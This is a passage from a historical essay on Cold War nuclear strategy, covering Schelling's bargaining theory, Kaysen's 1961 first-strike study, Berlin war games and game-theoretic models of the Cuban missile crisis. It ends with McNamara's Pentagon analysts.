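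Thomas Schelling proposed using a few nuclear weapons to frighten the Soviet leaders into bargaining. "Destroying the target is incidental to the message the detonation conveys", he wrote. He thought the difference between using one weapon and a hundred was what each side would conclude about the other's intentions and the risk of going further. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, Schelling wanted nuclear weapons to be used after the Soviets resisted a small force on the autobahn, with messages and visible restraint. He also wanted officials to work out beforehand how the Soviets might respond, including by firing a few nuclear weapons of their own.

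This was the "threat that leaves something to chance", applied to Berlin. Its weakness was that it depended on the Soviets recognising the first explosion as a gesture. Nitze raised this objection in a 1983 interview. If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided to get in the first full strike. He called it "a mug's game". If each side doubled the other's last move, ten moves would use 3,069 weapons, nearly all the weapons in the SIOP.

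Schelling's earlier work supports Nitze here, because Schelling's case for limited strikes assumed that neither side could disarm the other. In 1961 the Soviet force was small and exposed. A Soviet commander who saw one American bomb explode would have had good reason to fear that the rest would hit his missiles and bombers, and to launch them while he could.

Bundy sent Kennedy the paper on 21 July for a weekend at Hyannis Port, with a brief recommendation in a covering list where it was the eleventh of twelve items (*Memorandum for the President*, 1961). He called it "very intelligent" and advised that, if the president found it at all persuasive, he should start work in the Defense Department, where there was still "a hideous jump between conventional warfare and a single massive all-out blast". Bundy presented the paper as a reason to fill this gap in the plans and did not mention signalling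 or bargaining. He later wrote on a copy that it had made a "deep impression" on Kennedy. This is good evidence that the president read it, though the judgement of its effect came from the adviser who had recommended it.

The tenth item, an intelligence estimate, concluded instead that stronger conventional forces in NATO would make the nuclear deterrent more credible to the Soviets. Within days Kennedy asked for another $3.2 billion for defence, and declined to declare the national emergency that Nitze and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson had wanted.

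### Kaysen's first strike

The day before Bundy sent the paper, the military had briefed Kennedy on a surprise American attack on the Soviet Union. He asked how long Americans would have to stay in shelters afterwards, and ordered everyone present to keep even the subject of the meeting secret, according to The American Prospect (1994). By then, satellite photographs were showing how few missiles the Soviets had, so destroying them all began to look possible.

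Kaysen worked out how it might be done. According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon*, his partner was Henry Rowen, Wohlstetter's former co-author at RAND and by then a Pentagon official. The study went to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, on 5 September. Missiles were too few and too unreliable for the job, so Kaysen relied on bombers and had to determine how few would be enough.

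| Step in the calculation | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Home bases of Soviet long-range bombers | 46 |
| Aim points at up to eight intercontinental missile sites | 16 |
| Aim points for the first wave | 62 |
| Second targets that a bomber could reach within 20 minutes of its first | 21 |
| Bombers needed over their first targets | 41 |
| Bombers sent, allowing for the loss of a quarter | 55 |

Another 26 bases, which Soviet bombers would need as staging posts to reach America, could be hit an hour later. The plan had 88 aim points in all, compared with 1,077 in the SIOP. The American bombers would spread out, cross the Soviet border at low altitude where intelligence rated the air defences weak, and drop their first bombs within fifteen minutes of one another. Kaysen thought that the raid might kill between half a million and a million Soviet citizens, less than a hundredth of the toll expected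 from the SIOP.

The second half of the plan was bargaining. The United States would hold back most of its force and tell Khrushchev that his cities would be safe if he left American cities alone and accepted American terms. Kaysen used Schelling's idea of cities as hostages to make a disarming attack more attractive by giving the Soviets a reason not to fire the weapons that survived it.

If it failed to deter them, even a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 million and 13 million people, because a handful of large weapons could destroy New York and Chicago. In the study's words, "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill". The official minimum estimate of American deaths if the SIOP was carried out was 16 million.

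Schelling's formula shows why such a plan might matter in a crisis. Suppose that a full Soviet attack would kill 60 million Americans, and that the raid would limit deaths to 5 million. A president who counted only American deaths should then strike once he thought a Soviet attack more than about 8% likely. This threshold depends heavily on the raid's chance of failing. If the raid had one chance in five of failing completely, expected American deaths after a strike would rise to 16 million and the threshold to 27%.

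Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of the 88 aim points, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 41%, and at 95% it would be about 1%. Kaysen acknowledged that his numbers were rough. He noted that the Soviets might disperse their bombers, keep some in the air or have missile submarines at sea, and asked for careful operational studies before anyone relied on the idea.

Timing was probably the biggest difficulty. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported to Kennedy later that month that a fuelled Soviet missile with its crew on alert could be launched in five to ten minutes, while one on routine standby might take up to three hours. Kaysen's fifteen-minute window suited an attack on crews on routine standby, but he proposed the raid as a response to a serious American defeat in Germany, when Soviet crews would be at their most alert.

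Two members of the White House staff objected on moral grounds. According to Kaplan, Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's counsel, shouted that Kaysen was crazy, and Marcus Raskin, Kaysen's colleague, compared the work to that of the engineers who built the railways to the Nazi death camps. Kaysen's implicit defence in the study was that he was asking for a plan, not an attack, and that the alternative at that point in a war might be the SIOP. He had a case, since a president forced to choose between the two would have killed perhaps a hundred million fewer people by choosing the raid. But a frightened president is also more likely to order a first strike if its consequences seem tolerable.

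Kennedy received only a shortened version of Kaysen's text. Major William Smith of Taylor's staff prepared it under the same title, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), and Taylor gave it to Kennedy on 19 September. The summary includes the estimate of half a million to a million Soviet deaths. The declassified version mentions "rough calculations" of the damage to the United States but omits the estimate of 5 million to 13 million American dead, which was the figure most likely to deter a president.

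Even so, Kennedy's questions were sceptical. According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001), he asked whether an attack could spare cities, China or Eastern Europe, whether a small first strike was feasible, and what effect a false alarm would have. On 20 September he met General Thomas Power, the SAC commander, who distrusted the low estimates of Soviet missiles and advised striking first if general war became inevitable. Kennedy did not comment on the advice, but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch.

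Lemnitzer replied to the questions on 11 October. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence", promised more flexibility in the next version, and argued that a force that might not survive an attack could not risk waiting to choose its response. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's proposal, and points out that Lemnitzer did not object to striking first, since preemption was already in the plan. Field lists Berlin among the occasions when advocates of a first strike lost the argument. Field is right that no president ordered one, but the Chiefs rejected Kaysen's version because they preferred their own.

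### The September war games

While Taylor's staff were reading Kaysen's study, senior officials spent a weekend playing a war game about Berlin, which Nitze had arranged. His invitation, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation* (Nitze, 1961), told officials to call it a "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning", because a leak would have been damaging. RAND organised the game under contract, using a design that Schelling had developed with Lincoln Bloomfield and Max Millikan at MIT and Harvard. The proposed players included Bundy, Kaysen, Acheson and Henry Kissinger.

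Two teams of about four people played the Soviet government (Red) and the American government (Blue). They started with a written scenario in which some military step was imminent or under way. In each of four sessions, each team wrote its strategy at the same time as the other, stating its next move, what it expected the other side to do, and how it would respond to each possibility. A control team then worked out what would happen if both strategies went ahead, added events in other countries, and gave each side its own incomplete intelligence for the next session. Afterwards everyone read all the written material and argued about it.

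The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game* (1961) records the first game on 8–11 September and a second at Camp David from 29 September to 1 October. The teams were to find the best strategies they could, without trying to imitate real Soviet or American behaviour. Game theorists define a strategy as a plan that covers the opponent's possible moves, but nobody assigned payoffs or solved for an equilibrium. Nitze warned in a memorandum that the exercise could not predict outcomes or test policies, and that a single game "could not prove much". He hoped instead that players would learn how hard it is to read an enemy's intentions from his actions.

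In a much later interview with the broadcaster WGBH about the games of those years, Schelling said he had expected it to be easy to devise situations that would escalate to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he took part in was meant to study SAC's headquarters, on the theory that any war in Europe would turn nuclear so fast that the important decisions would be made there. After many games, little had ever happened at SAC. The control team fed both sides false information to make them more aggressive, but this rarely worked. According to Kaplan, one participant in the September games thought the most striking result was that they could not get a fight started.

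Schelling gave several reasons. Players regarded nuclear weapons as quite different from other weapons. They felt almost as strongly that American and Soviet soldiers must never shoot at each other, so the Red team preferred to use East German troops. High officials were cautious and would not do anything in a game that they would have thought reckless in real life, and they assumed that the Soviets were much the same. Each team also tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other.

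He also concluded that a platoon arriving within a day could achieve what would take a company after three days. In one game the Americans, British, French and Germans tried out an agreement that fixed in advance what they would do at each stage of a crisis. They ended up arguing about which stage they had reached instead of what to do next.

Schelling hoped the games showed that real escalation is hard to start. They are some evidence of this, and they agree with the earlier political games at RAND and MIT. But Americans played the Soviet side, and the players faced neither two weeks of lost sleep nor real radar warnings. The result also counts against Schelling's July paper. If American officials would not use one nuclear weapon even in a game, the Soviets had reason to doubt that the United States would use one over Berlin, and the officials had reason to doubt that they could control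 what followed.

### A tradition or a taboo

Schelling came to think that his players' reluctance to use nuclear weapons was worth protecting. In his theory of coordination, enemies who want to keep a war limited but cannot negotiate need a limit that both can recognise without discussing it. He argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no nuclears" is simple enough to be such a limit, but "some nuclears" is not, since nobody can say why ten should be allowed and eleven forbidden, or why airfields may be hit but not bridges. A small tactical nuclear weapon may do no more damage than a large conventional bomb, but using it would break the one rule that both sides understood.

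Schelling did not take the tradition of nuclear non-use for granted. His 2005 Nobel lecture, reprinted as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, quotes John Foster Dulles telling the National Security Council in February 1953 that "we should break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. By 2005 nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for sixty years, and Schelling thought each year had made another year of restraint more likely.

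The same man also proposed setting off a nuclear weapon as a message. Both ideas assume that everybody regards nuclear weapons as different from other weapons, which would make using one an unmistakable signal. But using one would also have broken the limit that gave the signal its force. After a first shot over Berlin, both sides would have had to find a new limit in the middle of a battle, with no obvious place to stop.

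In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues instead that leaders came to see nuclear use as morally wrong and unworthy of a civilised country, and that this revulsion restrained them even when they had little reason to fear retaliation. Schelling treats the rule against using nuclear weapons as a boundary that both sides find useful, while Tannenwald argues that it also changes what people are prepared to consider, so that a leader who feels the taboo does not weigh costs and benefits at all.

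The Berlin papers fit neither account perfectly. Kaysen, Nitze and Power discussed first strikes openly and in numerical terms, so Kennedy's advisers had no general taboo on the subject in 1961. But Sorensen and Raskin reacted much as Tannenwald would expect, and she describes the taboo as growing gradually over the period. The players' caution could have come from either source, or from fear, because the Soviets could still have destroyed several American cities. A better test would be a case in which the enemy could not retaliate.

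### What Kennedy did

The two lines of analysis came together on the evening of 10 October, when Kennedy's advisers discussed a plan for a Berlin war that Nitze's group had prepared. The plan began with diplomatic and naval pressure, moved to conventional fighting, and ended with three nuclear stages. In the first, the allies would use a few weapons, mainly to show that they were willing to use them. In the second, they would use more to gain a local advantage. The third was general war. Kennedy asked whether they could really carry out the first two without causing the third.

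Nitze thought that limited nuclear use would tempt the Soviets to strike first, so the United States should seriously consider making the first full strike itself, in which case he believed it could "in some real sense be victorious." Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disagreed, because neither side could be sure of winning by going first. Nitze's conclusion is alarming, but his reasoning fairly applies the theory of surprise attack to two forces that could each gain by striking first. Schelling's signal looked safe only if one ignored the first strike that Kaysen had just shown to be conceivable.

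Kennedy approved the plan on 23 October as National Security Action Memorandum 109, with the nuclear stages still in it. That month the CIA also completed *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961), an estimate of how the Soviets and the NATO allies would react to different kinds of selective nuclear use. Schelling's idea had become official policy within four months. It had other sources too, since American strategists had been writing about limited nuclear war for years and NATO's planners were already looking for steps short of the SIOP. But the plan's emphasis on demonstration over destruction is close to Schelling's, and Bundy had given the president Schelling's paper when the planning was starting. The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the hotline.

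Schelling's analysis therefore widened the options on paper, but the added options were nuclear. The options Kennedy could have used without much risk of general war, namely extra divisions, an airlift and negotiation, came from soldiers and diplomats. Kaysen's analysis made a first strike look feasible to a few officials for a few weeks. It prompted some searching questions from Kennedy but led to no new plan. At the end of the crisis, Kennedy's only large nuclear option was still the SIOP.

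The order of events also makes it hard to credit either analysis with ending the crisis. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October, six days before Kennedy approved the new plan. The Wall had already stopped the flight of East Germans, which some American officials thought had been Khrushchev's main worry. In *Living in the Question* (Gould 2003), a set of discussions with participants in the crisis, Raymond Garthoff of the State Department recalls both this defensive reading and the more common view that Khrushchev wanted to break up NATO. Kennedy had accepted the Wall, strengthened his conventional forces and begun a private correspondence with Khrushchev, and he would probably have done all of this without either economist's work.

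American and Soviet tanks still faced each other at the end of October at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall, before both sides pulled back. On 21 October, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, had announced with Kennedy's approval that American nuclear forces could devastate the Soviet Union even after a surprise attack. He added that the Americans knew Soviet boasts about missiles were hollow. Schelling's theory of stability implied that a country with an exposed and outnumbered force would feel pressure to act. Within a year Khrushchev was secretly shipping missiles to Cuba.

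## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

American U-2s photographed the launch sites in Cuba on 14 and 15 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures on the 16th. The Soviets were installing about forty missiles, perhaps ten times the number in the Soviet Union that could reach the United States. The shorter-range ones could hit Washington, and the others could hit most major American cities. Kennedy gathered advisers, later called the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, and kept the discovery secret while they argued. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine, and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October.

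Writers on strategy have since treated the thirteen-day crisis as the model case of brinkmanship, which means pressing an opponent by creating a risk of nuclear war that both sides share. If brinkmanship has ever worked, it probably worked here.

### Chicken and the arithmetic of shared risk

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. The table shows a nuclear version with invented numbers, with the American result listed first.

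| | Soviet Union gives way | Soviet Union stands firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States gives way | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| United States stands firm | 5, −5 | −100, −100 |

Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither side has a move that is best whatever the other does. Each should stand firm if the other will give way, and give way if the other will stand firm. The game has two equilibria in which one side wins and the other loses, and the mathematics does not determine which side wins. With these numbers, standing firm is the better choice only for a government that thinks the other side is more than 95% likely to give way.

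Each government therefore wants to convince the other that it will never swerve. But a threat to start a nuclear war over the missiles is a threat to lose 100 to avoid losing 5, and no opponent should believe it. Schelling compared this to a man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both himself and his companion unless the companion rows. The companion won't believe him, but may start rowing if the man rocks the boat so hard that it could tip over. Schelling's "brink" is a slope that gets steeper and has uneven footing, where nobody knows exactly how likely he is to slip.

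The numbers in the table determine how much risk a government should accept. Giving way means a loss of 5. If the government only wants to avoid that loss and counts any other peaceful outcome as 0, standing firm with a probability *p* of war has an expected loss of *p* × 100, which is better than giving way as long as *p* is below 5%. If the government also counted the 5 it would gain when the other side gave way, its limit would be 10/105, or about 9.5%. In general, the limit is the value at stake divided by the loss from war. The side with the higher limit can outlast the other, so the contest should favour whoever cares more about the issue or fears war less.

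The rule assumes that giving way carries no risk of war. If accepting the missiles carried a 10% chance of a later war over Berlin, the expected loss from giving way would be 15 and the tolerable risk would rise to 15%. This reasoning is a milder form of the argument for preventive war and has the same weakness.

Schelling used the word compellence for threats meant to make an opponent act or stop what he is doing, as opposed to deterring him. A deterrent threat can sit unused for years. A compellent threat usually has to start doing harm at once and continue until the opponent complies, and if the harm is a risk of war, the risk accumulates. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and has a known chance of setting off total war. At 1% a day, the chance of war is 4.9% after five days and 9.6% after ten. The daily risk can also be set too high. If the opponent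 needs three days to comply, the chance of war in that time is 3% at a daily risk of 1%, but 49% at a daily risk of 20%.

A leader can also persuade himself to exceed his own limit on risk. On the tenth day, the next spin still adds only 1% to the risk, an expected loss of 1, and it might win a prize worth 5. He should continue if he thinks the opponent is more than about 20% likely to back down that day. The opponent can reason the same way, and together they can reach a total risk that neither would have accepted at the start.

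### A model of the thirteen days

In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the crisis as a game of Chicken with one step for each day from 16 to 28 October. Every day, each side decides whether to give way. If neither does, war breaks out that day with a set probability, which rises as the crisis goes on. Each side's payoff is 1 for winning, −1 for losing, and somewhere between 0 and −10 for war. Every value in that range is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. On these assumptions, one government in ten prefers war to losing and so never gives way.

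The solution works backwards from the last day to find, for each day, the cost of war above which a government would give way. That level falls from 9.9 on 16 October to 4.3 on 22 October and 1.4 on 27 October. Dixit and colleagues give these daily results in the 2019 version of the paper:

| Date | Assumed chance of war if neither gives way | Chance that each side gives way | Resulting chance of war that day |
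| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 October | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 22 October | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| 24 October | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 26 October | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| 27 October | 75% | 21% | 46% |
| 28 October | 100% | 16% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the crisis reaches the day in question. Most usefully, it shows that the governments most afraid of war drop out early, so only the stubborn ones still face each other on the later days.

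Dixit and colleagues put the total chance of disaster over the thirteen days at 58%, but their daily figures imply a total of about 16%. In their model, each side has a 57% chance of having given way by the end of 22 October, so there is only about a 19% chance that neither has, and the players seldom reach the very dangerous last days. The 16% comes from weighting each day's danger by the chance of getting that far. The published total matches a calculation that allows for concessions on the previous day but ignores all the earlier ones.

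Even the 16% figure depends on guesses, as Dixit and colleagues say of all their numbers, so it is not really an estimate of the danger in 1962. They found little change when they varied the maximum cost of war from 5 to 20, but the assumed daily risks matter much more. Kennedy's guess of 20% on the day the blockade began supports the middle of the range, and the 100% on the last day reflects American plans to attack. If the assumed risk for 27 October were 10% instead of 75%, the chance of war that day could not be above 10%, whatever the two sides did.

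The model also starts the contest on 16 October, although Khrushchev did not learn until the 22nd that the Americans had found his missiles and could hardly have given way before then. It also does not allow for a compromise, which is how the crisis ended.

### What the tapes show

Kennedy had secretly installed a taping system, and his brother Robert was the only other member of ExComm who knew about it. According to University of Virginia Press' *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, the system recorded every ExComm meeting in whole or in part, but it missed the discussions at the State Department that neither Kennedy attended. The tapes are much better evidence than the memoirs. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, the Kennedy Library historian who was the first outsider to hear the tapes writes that the recording of the first meeting was enough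 to shake his trust in *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir.

Until 18 October nearly everyone assumed that the United States would attack. The options were to bomb the missile sites, bomb more widely or invade, and Kennedy discussed a timetable for air strikes that weekend. Defense Secretary McNamara had suggested a blockade on the first day, and it gained support for several reasons. George Ball of the State Department compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. The Joint Chiefs wanted a massive attack and said they would rather do nothing than bomb only the missile sites. The CIA reported that some missiles were already operational, so an attack might lead the Soviets to fire them. On 20 October the blockade won a straw vote by 11 to 6.

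These reasons came from morality, military advice and intelligence. In the exchanges that Dixit and colleagues quote, nobody compares payoffs or proposes raising the risk of war to frighten Khrushchev. The closest they come to Schelling's ideas is a worry about delay. Kennedy remarked on 22 October that he didn't think the United States would be better off if the missiles were "just sitting there", and three days later Bundy said that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". Both saw that a blockade with no deadline lets the opponent stall, which was one of Schelling's points about compellence. Bundy had also sent Kennedy Schelling's paper on Berlin the year before, but they could have noticed this problem without Schelling's theory.

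Nitze, who also sat on ExComm, had a different theory. He liked the blockade because it was the smallest of three steps, with bombing and invasion to follow if it failed. He was sure the Soviets would not escalate in the face of American nuclear superiority, and *America's Cold Warrior* quotes his later claim that his colleagues could not logically have held any other view. On this theory, the United States could win without running much risk.

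Kennedy thought about risk constantly, but mostly as a reason to hold back. TIME traces his choice of the blockade to a recorded meeting with the Joint Chiefs on the fourth morning, and reports that he thought possibilities had to be treated as probabilities when the result could be war with the Soviet Union. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), which follows the reasoning of individual ExComm members, finds that the Soviet ability to retaliate strongly influenced their choices. By the simple rule, a president who thinks the chance of war is 20% and still goes ahead must value what he stands to gain at no less than a fifth of the harm of nuclear war. Kennedy more likely thought that giving way was dangerous too. He told ExComm that Khrushchev could use the missiles to force the West out of Berlin, and Khrushchev did plan an ultimatum on Berlin for late November.

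Kennedy would almost certainly have chosen the blockade without Schelling. The theory describes what he did better than it explains why he did it.

### The blockade and the trade

The blockade fits Schelling's advice in some ways. It was a small step, unlikely to start a war at once, and it left the next dangerous move to the captains of Soviet ships. But Schelling wanted the threatener to give up control of the risk, so that only the opponent could end it, and Kennedy kept trying to regain control. He and McNamara wanted the Navy to place its line closer to Cuba, let obviously civilian ships through, and disable rather than sink any ship that defied the blockade. The Navy mostly followed its standard procedures anyway. Kennedy also asked Nitze to have the Chiefs repeat the order that nobody could fire the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey without presidential permission, and he insisted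 ("Well, let's do it again, Paul") when Nitze told him it was unnecessary.

Khrushchev noticed the restraint, which seems to have reduced Kennedy's leverage. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a private letter offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Then he publicly demanded that the Americans also take their missiles out of Turkey. Dixit and colleagues think he was encouraged because the Navy had boarded only one ship, the *Marucla*, and let it go after a quick inspection, and because the columnist Walter Lippmann had proposed the same trade in print. The theory predicts such a loss of leverage, because a threat that works through risk weakens when the risk falls.

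President Kennedy also offered a concession. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and promised that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. He also promised that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within months, as long as the Soviets never mentioned that part of the deal. Robert Kennedy asked for an answer within a day. The Jupiters were obsolete, and the United States already wanted to replace them with a Polaris submarine, so removing them would do little harm beyond weakening Turkish confidence. Nitze thought even that was too much, because other allies would conclude that Washington would trade away their security in a crisis.

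A concession can lower the risk of war needed to make an opponent back down. If Khrushchev's loss would be 5 from defeat and 100 from war, he should hold out until the risk of war reaches 5%. If the offer cuts his loss from defeat to 2, he should give way at 2%. Schelling's account of threats left room for such concessions, since he insisted that an opponent must expect to be better off complying. But the trade was still secret when he published *Arms and Influence* in 1966, and for years the crisis looked like a victory won by resolve alone.

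### Why Khrushchev withdrew

Soviet records show that on 22 October, before Kennedy spoke on television, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, resolved not to let the crisis lead to war. On the 23rd, Khrushchev ordered some Soviet ships to turn back. TIME's *We are eyeball to eyeball* reports that when news of this came on the 24th, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said "the other fellow just blinked". By the 25th the Presidium was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but agreed to "look around" for a better bargain first. The Americans did not know about these Soviet decisions.

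Khrushchev apparently decided to give in on 28 October before he received Robert Kennedy's message through Dobrynin, which then strengthened his decision. If so, the trade over Turkey made it easier for him to accept defeat but did not cause him to give in.

Khrushchev most likely withdrew the missiles because he feared war, since his decision followed the most frightening day of the crisis. But it is hard to say which fear mattered. Schelling's theory emphasizes the risk that war might start by accident. Khrushchev also had good reason to expect a deliberate attack, because the Americans were planning an air strike for the 29th or 30th, with an invasion likely to follow. The United States had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, so it could attack without choosing nuclear war. Nitze concluded that superior force had won. The Soviet record does not settle the matter, because invasion,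 accident and nuclear inferiority all gave Khrushchev reasons to stop.

### Risks that no leader chose

Four dangerous episodes fell on or around Saturday, 27 October, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered any of them.

An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and the American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. A local Soviet commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down another U-2 over Cuba. Castro had told his gunners to fire on American aircraft and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order.

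American ships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a crew member, said at a conference in Havana in 2002 that three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and that one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), which Dixit and colleagues summarise, gives more weight to chance. In Plokhy's account, American aircraft dropped flares to photograph the submarine, and the captain thought he was under attack. He ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov was still outside because a signals officer had got stuck with his searchlight in the conning tower. He therefore saw an American destroyer signal an apology, and the captain cancelled the order.

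The Soviets also had short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba for use against invading troops. The Presidium had forbidden General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to use nuclear weapons, but it had twice drafted and then cancelled orders that would have let him do so if the Americans invaded. American reconnaissance found the launchers on 26 October. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Kennedy never understood that these weapons could destroy a landing force on the beaches, and by the 27th McNamara was arguing for an invasion.

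These incidents support the theory in one sense. Schelling had written that governments can slide into war through panic, faulty information, misused authority or mechanical failure, and that Saturday fits his description. Both leaders became readier to settle as they saw events slipping away from them. A threat of deliberate nuclear war would have been hard to believe, but the danger of an accidental one was obvious. *America's Cold Warrior* argues that the chance of an unauthorised Jupiter launch "negated" what Schelling had said about nuclear signalling. That is true of his proposal to fire a few weapons over Berlin as a message, which assumed that both sides would stay in control, but not of brinkmanship, which assumes that they might lose control.

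Yet the same incidents show why using the theory as a guide to action is reckless. A risk has to be visible to put pressure on an opponent. The torpedo on B-59 gave Khrushchev no leverage, because the Americans didn't know about it, but it could still have started a war. Suppose a president will accept a 5% risk of war, sees dangers that add up to 3%, and faces another 10% that he cannot see. He will carry on, with a total risk of nearly 13%. Dividing the stake by the cost of war may be a sound way to find the highest acceptable risk, but nobody who uses this rule knows the actual risk to compare with it.

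Trained analysts were no better than others at estimating the probability of war. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who served on one of the crisis working groups, thought at the time that it was between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. He and his superiors reasoned that, given American superiority, a rational Khrushchev had to back down. Kennedy later put the probability between one in three and even. Ellsberg came to believe that the senior officials who saw a greater risk had been right, because he had pictured two governments making choices and had not known how far their leaders were losing control. Here formal reasoning made the crisis look safer than it was.

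Dixit and colleagues defend the theory by arguing that the crisis had more than two players. Generals, ships' captains and political rivals on each side had their own aims, which made a loss of control believable. They may be right, but then the risk that gives a threat its force comes from people the leader making the threat cannot command. That leader also needs to be able to reduce the risk quickly once the opponent complies, yet General LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

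### Later tests, and luck

One crisis is weak evidence, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, and reported in 2013 that threats from countries with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than threats from others. In the same year, Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of opponents in crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Both results can be true. Nuclear weapons may add little to most compellent threats, as Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence would suggest, while a larger arsenal helps in the rare crises between nuclear powers.

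Neither study tests brinkmanship directly, because nobody can measure how much risk the leaders ran. Kroenig's pairings also come from only about twenty crises, and the United States was the stronger side in many of them, so it is hard to separate the effect of its arsenal from its other advantages. Researchers also have to judge who won each crisis. Most people would count the missile crisis as an American victory, although Kennedy gave up the Jupiter missiles and promised not to invade Cuba.

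Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that Schelling's theory leaves out human decisions. They argue that an accident doesn't start a nuclear war alone, because someone must still choose how to respond. Kennedy declined to bomb the missile site that had shot down the U-2, though his advisers expected a strike. In their account, the risk comes from people who may panic, misread a warning, lose their tempers or fail to control their subordinates. Opponents know this about each other, so a threat can work even when a leader never gives up the decision. They also describe biases that make leaders underrate the danger, such as an illusion of control and a tendency to see the enemy as more united than it is.

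Pauly and McDermott's account improves on the roulette wheel, because in 1962 each accident was followed by a decision. But they illustrate it with examples rather than test it, and parts of the crisis don't fit it. When Khrushchev's second letter arrived, ExComm concluded that hard-liners had forced it on him or even pushed him aside. In fact the Presidium had approved both letters, and there was no such split. Pauly and McDermott also limit their argument to countries with secure second-strike forces, which the Soviet Union barely had in 1962.

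Other writers give most of the credit to luck. Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) is the fullest statement of this view, and the Arkhipov story is its strongest evidence. Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the crisis and thought him too cautious, attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck" in 1969, so people can credit luck without agreeing with Kennedy's approach.

The crisis's peaceful ending is weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. Suppose you began by thinking that a 1% risk and a 50% risk were equally likely. The crisis would end peacefully 99 times in 100 at the lower risk and half the time at the higher one, so after seeing peace you should still give the 50% figure a probability of about one in three. The details of that Saturday are better evidence than the outcome, and they make Ellsberg's original estimate very hard to defend.

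Kennedy and Khrushchev seem to have drawn the same conclusion, and within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Others learned a different lesson. A Soviet official told John McCloy, who had helped with the negotiations, "You'll never do this to us again", and the Soviet Union set out to catch up in missiles. Nitze wanted to preserve the American lead. McNamara, who had told ExComm that the missiles in Cuba changed the military balance "not at all", had to decide how many missiles the United States needed.

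## McNamara's Pentagon and the size of the American arsenal, 1961–1980

By the end of the Cuban crisis, Robert McNamara had spent nearly two years trying to settle how many nuclear weapons were enough. He had left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company in January 1961 to run the Pentagon, and he hired RAND analysts to help him. Charles Hitch, the economist who had warned against planning on best guesses, took charge of the budget. Alain Enthoven, also from RAND, led the systems analysts under him. William Kaufmann, a political scientist, came as a consultant. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), a study of Kaufmann's papers, describes him drafting speeches and reports for seven defence secretaries and calling himself a "ghost-writer". These theorists worked directly for the man who made the decisions, so no memo is needed to show that their ideas could reach him.

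### A nuclear war that spared cities

Kaufmann had learned about deterrence from Bernard Brodie at Yale. In a 1954 essay he argued that a threat deters only if the enemy believes that it can be carried out, that it would do him more harm than he could gain, and that it would be carried out. Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation did not meet the last condition, since nobody expected the United States to start a nuclear war over another Korea. Kaufmann's remedy was stronger conventional forces. At RAND he also worked on how to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed. The United States would attack Soviet bombers and missiles, leave the cities alone, and keep a protected reserve aimed at them, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. This was Schelling's idea of hostages, which Kaysen also used in his Berlin study.

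The Air Force was an unlikely supporter of Kaufmann's idea of sparing some targets. SAC had long put Soviet air bases at the top of its target list, but it saw no point in sparing anything else. Fred Kaplan reports that when Kaufmann explained the idea to General Thomas Power, Power replied that if two Americans and one Russian were left alive at the end of the war, "we win!"

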